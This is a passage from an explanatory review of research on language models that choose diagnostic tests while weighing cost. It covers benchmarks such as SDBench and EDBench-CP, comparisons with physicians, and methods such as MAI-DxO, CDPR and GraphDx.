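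Tests cost what a large US health system charged in 2023, and a round of questions costs $300, the assumed price of a visit. Ordering a test ends the visit, so a model that asks three questions together pays $300, while one that orders tests between them pays $900 for the same answers. Models therefore have a reason to finish their questions before ordering the first test.

For comparison, 21 physicians from the United States and Britain worked on the 56 newest cases. The table gives the 2025 results. GPT-4o and o3 are OpenAI models.

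| Who chose the tests | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 as a panel, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 as a panel, without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several o3 panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The models' figures cover all 304 cases, but the models tended to do even better on the 56 the physicians saw, so easier cases don't explain the gap.

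The panel, called MAI-DxO, is a single language model playing five roles. One role keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and another picks up to three tests that best distinguish between them. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and a fifth checks for mistakes. The panel's method is close to one-step selection, since it doesn't calculate a whole plan.

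In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. o3 alone suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain MRI and a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and gave the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered from the first round that the patient might have swallowed something in the hospital, and asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. The answer was yes, and a test for toxic alcohols supported it. The whole work-up cost $795. Nori and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, but on average, too, the panel with a budget was about as accurate as o3 alone for less than a third of the cost.

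The combined panels cost $4,788 more per case than the panel on a budget and solved 5.6 more cases in every 100, which is about $85,000 for each extra correct diagnosis. Whether that is worth the money may depend on whether the disease can be treated, but SDBench doesn't measure the benefit of a diagnosis.

The comparison overstates how well the models do against physicians. The researchers told the physicians not to use search engines or other references, and all 21 were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist. However, OpenAI has released stronger models since o3, so the scores understate what newer models can do.

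A bigger problem for judging the choice of tests is that SDBench includes no patients who are healthy or have harmless complaints. A model that always suspected a rare disease could do well on SDBench but send healthy people for scans in an ordinary clinic. Nori and colleagues therefore couldn't measure false positives. Their costs also leave out pain, risk and delay, so they count only the price of a biopsy.

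### Chest pain in the emergency department

*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) introduces EDBench-CP, a benchmark that comes closer to everyday medicine. It is built from 9,302 visits to a Boston emergency department by patients with chest pain. The most common final diagnosis is "chest pain", which usually means that the doctors ruled out the dangerous causes and found no other. But the hospital admitted all of these patients, so the benchmark leaves out everyone whom doctors sent home.

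In EDBench-CP, taking a medical history and examining the patient are free. An ECG costs $15, a blood draw $45 and a CT scan of the chest arteries $281. EDBench-CP gives results only for tests the real doctors did, whereas SDBench invents missing results. If the model orders a test the doctors never did, it is charged but gets no result. This keeps the evidence genuine, but it penalizes the model for ordering a sensible test that the doctors happened not to order.

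The researchers tried ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 400 of the visits. Another language model graded each diagnosis from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as correct. In 139 visits the cause was time-critical, such as a heart attack, a pulmonary embolism or a torn aorta. A score of 1 or 2 on one of these visits counted as a dangerous miss. The table shows results for five of the models when they were given written ECG reports rather than images.

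| Model | Average score | Median cost | Time-critical diagnoses missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3.33 | $105 | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3.25 | $374 | 24.5% |
| Hulu-Med-30A3 (medical) | 3.08 | $420 | 25.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.98 | $341 | 35.3% |
| Lingshu-32B (medical) | 2.73 | $326 | 45.3% |

Qwen3.8 was the most accurate and the cheapest model, but it was right only about half the time. It also missed 42 of the 139 time-critical diagnoses, compared with 34 for Qwen3.6. The difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason to report dangerous misses separately. Qwen3.8 may have had an advantage, because the researchers used it to rewrite the histories that every model started from and adjusted the grading instructions using its answers.

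Wu and colleagues also gave each model only the initial description, and then the entire record at once, to separate skill at choosing tests from skill at interpreting them. Every model did much better with the entire record. Most models got between 40% and 80% of that improvement when they had to choose their own tests. Qwen3.8 got 74%. Gemma got only 27%, even though its tests cost almost as much as ordering every test in the record.

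In SDBench, by contrast, models that spent more were generally more accurate. The difference may come from the cases. Diagnosing a rare disease often requires one particular expensive test, while much of the evidence about chest pain comes from the patient's account, an ECG and repeated blood tests.

A common error was to let one result decide the diagnosis. Some models took one normal result for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, as proof that the heart was fine. Others ruled out a heart attack and then never ordered the CT scan that would have found an embolism or a torn aorta. Across all ten models, 77% of the work-ups for patients with an embolism included the scan. The diagnosis was correct in 84% of the work-ups with the scan and 44% of those without it.

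The YEARS rule, which uses three questions and a blood test to assess a suspected embolism, might have done better. It sends about 96% of patients who have an embolism for a scan. The comparison is rough, because doctors use YEARS only once they suspect an embolism, and the models weren't told to suspect one. Qwen3.8 also spent too little on the 16 patients with a torn or enlarged aorta. Its median spending on them was $193, less than the price of the scan, so at least half of them were never scanned.

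Stopping too soon could be just as harmful. One patient had missed dialysis and had a troponin level 39 times the upper limit. Qwen3.8 wrote that the cause was kidney failure, which can raise troponin by itself, and that a further rise would settle whether this was right. After spending $93, it diagnosed non-cardiac chest pain without paying $45 to repeat the blood test. The patient had had a heart attack, which the same model diagnosed when given the whole record.

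Other models kept ordering tests when they should have stopped. About 60% of Hulu-Med's requests returned no result, often because it ordered the same missing test repeatedly until it reached the 20-step limit. It spent an average of $1,131 per patient, nearly twice the $608 that every test in the record would have cost.

Better test selection would not fix everything. In 45% of the failures, the model also failed when it had the whole record.

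Four emergency physicians in Hangzhou, China, tried the same task. On the 307 visits that Wu and colleagues kept for the comparison, the physicians were right 36.8% of the time at a median cost of $613, while Qwen3.8 was right 57.0% of the time at $105. The physicians missed 33.6% of the time-critical diagnoses and the model missed 24.8%, but individual physicians missed anywhere from 26% to 50%.

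The physicians are a weak baseline because they read machine-translated records in unfamiliar software, and scans are cheap and quick in their hospitals. The researchers also discarded 70 attempts in which a physician took fewer than two actions or finished in under 30 seconds, which suggests that some physicians didn't treat the exercise like real work.

### When more tests make the answer worse

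Free evidence can make a language model's answers worse, although according to Good's theorem it can't make an ideal reasoner's decisions worse on average. In *Safe to Stop?* (September 2026), Wu and Rus trained a small model to diagnose patients with abdominal pain by choosing among nine diagnoses and 12 groups of tests. They then made it continue through all 12 groups for 367 patients.

| Tests requested | Wrong diagnoses |
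|---|---|
| None, history only | 28.3% |
| 1 | 27.5% |
| 4 | 30.0% |
| 8 | 35.7% |
| 12 | 34.3% |

The full work-up left 22 more patients with a wrong diagnosis than the history alone.

Good's theorem assumes that the reasoner updates probabilities correctly. If it doesn't, even a free test can do harm. In the worked example, suppose that 5% of patients are ill and the cheap test is free. A positive result raises the probability of illness to 11%, which is below the treatment threshold of 20%, so the doctor should treat nobody. Now add a second free test that always agrees with the first. An ideal reasoner would ignore it. A model that counted the second positive result as new evidence would put the probability at 23% and treat everyone who tested positive. Of every 1,000 patients, it would treat about 48 who are ill and 380 who are healthy, for an average loss of 380 per patient.

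In EDBench-CP, many of the errors that language models still made with the full record came from fixating on one abnormal finding and neglecting the patient's history. Each extra test gives a model another chance to make this mistake.

Missing data probably made the problem worse in the abdominal pain study. At every stage, between 62% and 79% of requests returned no recorded result. A missing result reveals little, though it hints at which tests the real doctors thought worth doing. A model might wrongly treat it as evidence that the patient was well. The study therefore shows that this model handled incomplete records badly, not that real test results are harmful.

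*ActiveMedAgent* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives another example of too much evidence, reporting 175 cases in which a model was right with selected evidence but wrong with all of it. GPT-4o-mini identified one patient's eye disease from two sources of information costing $120, but ranked the correct diagnosis lower when the researchers added eye scans, which brought the cost to $570. The count leaves out cases in which the extra evidence corrected a mistake, but Ma and colleagues report that selecting evidence also did better overall on their three sets of cases.

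All ten models in EDBench-CP improved when they received the whole record, so more evidence is not always harmful. The risk of harm seems greatest when a weak model receives many results that are missing, repetitive or irrelevant.

If a model handles extra tests badly, it needs a good rule for when to stop ordering them, and its own confidence may not provide one. Wu and Rus checked how well the model's built-in stopping score could tell its wrong diagnoses from its right ones. Given one of each, the score identified the wrong one 55% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. A separate program they trained on the model's mistakes did so 85% of the time.

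They used this program to decide whether to accept a diagnosis, continue testing or pass the patient to a doctor. It accepted a diagnosis for 79% of patients after an average of 0.68 tests, and 16.9% of those diagnoses were wrong. When the model decided when to stop, it diagnosed every patient after an average of 1.53 tests, and 30.8% of the diagnoses were wrong.

Most of that improvement came from referring the difficult patients. Another version of the rule ordered no tests, referred 15% of patients and was wrong about 20.2% of the rest. The results are also preliminary. Wu and Rus had seen the correct answers for these patients while developing the method. When they repeated the design on 20 different splits of the development data, the main rule met its targets in only six.

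### Teaching models to weigh cost

MAI-DxO relies on instructions to keep costs down. Researchers have also trained models to account for cost, or moved the cost calculation outside the model.

Peng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CDPR*, used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error with a numerical reward. Rewarding only correct diagnoses would give a wasteful work-up the same reward as an efficient one. CDPR therefore looks for points in a work-up where the model's choice of next step varies from one attempt to another. It tries up to four of the likely choices, follows each for up to three steps, and scores what happens:

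score = 1 if the diagnosis is correct − penalty for each test − penalty for each dollar − penalty for each unavailable test

The model receives extra credit if its choice scored better than the average of the alternatives. Because the trials run several steps ahead, the model can get credit for choosing a test that makes a later test more useful, which one-step selection would miss.

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 23,377 hospital cases from MIMIC-IV, the Boston database that is also the source of EDBench-CP. They tested it on other MIMIC-IV cases and on two sets from elsewhere. The table shows the share of correct diagnoses and the average cost of tests.

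| Model | MIMIC-IV | ClinicalBench | Private hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 32.4%, $40 | 44.9%, $20 | 26.0%, $35 |
| Trained only to be correct | 47.3%, $52 | 51.7%, $34 | 29.4%, $33 |
| Trained with CDPR | 53.1%, $37 | 59.1%, $17 | 30.1%, $17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.9%, $63 | 56.0%, $18 | 37.0%, $67 |

Rewarding only correct diagnoses improved accuracy but raised spending on two of the three sets. CDPR was more accurate and cheaper on all three. Much of the saving came from its penalty for each dollar spent. Removing the penalty left accuracy on MIMIC-IV almost unchanged at 52.1% but raised the cost to $79.

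GPT-5.4, a much larger OpenAI model from 2026, had no special training for the task. It was ten percentage points behind CDPR on the Boston cases but seven ahead at the private hospital, at four times the cost. Part of CDPR's lead in Boston probably comes from training on that hospital's records. Another hospital might need to train CDPR on its own cases to get the same benefit.

Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GraphDx*, left the language model unchanged. They used one to build a map linking diseases, symptoms and tests. During a work-up, an ordinary program scores the possible diagnoses against this map and ranks each test by

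usefulness ÷ (1 + cost × invasiveness)

The language model receives the ranking and makes the final choice. A test is rated more useful if it checks for symptoms that are typical of the leading diagnoses or that distinguish between them. Because the ranking uses a ratio of information to cost, it can favour cheap tests that achieve little. Multiplying cost by invasiveness also means that a very cheap test has almost no penalty, however dangerous it is. Adding the expected harm to the price would avoid this.

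The method still did well on simulated patients. The table shows the success rate, as judged by another language model, and the average cost of tests for 200 MIMIC-IV cases.

| Method | With DeepSeek-V3 | With Llama-3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 56.8%, $737 | 50.3%, $1,164 |
| MAI-DxO panel | 45.0%, $1,497 | 30.8%, $1,820 |
| GraphDx | 83.0%, $341 | 82.2%, $712 |

On another set of cases, Tan and colleagues gave Llama-3.3 the map but not the program's ranking of tests. Success rose from 65.7% to 77.5%, and adding the program raised it to 88.3%. The map and the program therefore contributed about equally to accuracy, but most of the saving came from the map.

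GraphDx had an advantage because its map included the diseases it was tested on. When the researchers left a patient's disease out of the map, GraphDx with DeepSeek-V3 scored an average of 7.7 out of 10, still better than the 6.7 for DeepSeek-V3 alone. The cost figures are less certain because they came from a language model whose estimates differed from experts' by an average of $226, more than half the apparent saving with DeepSeek-V3.

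The poor results for the MAI-DxO panel conflict with those of Nori and colleagues, who found that it made every capable model they tried more accurate. Tan and colleagues suggest that weaker models struggle to follow the panel's complicated instructions. But the panel competes with their own method, and they may not have set it up as well as its designers would have. A hospital should test the panel with its chosen model before assuming that it will save money.

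Training sometimes produces a very simple testing sequence. *SCOPE-AD* (Yu, Koychev and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to sort people into those with normal cognition, mild impairment or Alzheimer's disease. The model could request memory and thinking tests for $50, or choose from blood tests, spinal fluid tests and brain scans costing up to $2,975 each. It nearly always requested the $50 tests and stopped. At an average cost of $50.46, it scored 77.7% on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives the three groups equal weight. Buying every available test raised the score to only 79.6%, for $5,889.

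That is strong evidence for doing the cheap test first when the aim is to sort people into these groups. But doctors define the groups largely by how well people think and remember, so a cognitive test has an advantage. Yu and colleagues removed the scores that defined the groups, but the remaining ones probably measure similar abilities. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug that targets a protein in the brain might still need a scan to show that the protein is there.

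All these scores come from past records or simulated patients, so they don't measure what happens to people whose tests a model chooses. A record can't show whether doing the tests in a different order would have delayed treatment, or whether a test the doctors never ordered would have injured the patient. Wu and colleagues plan a larger comparison with physicians at several hospitals, but it will also use past cases.
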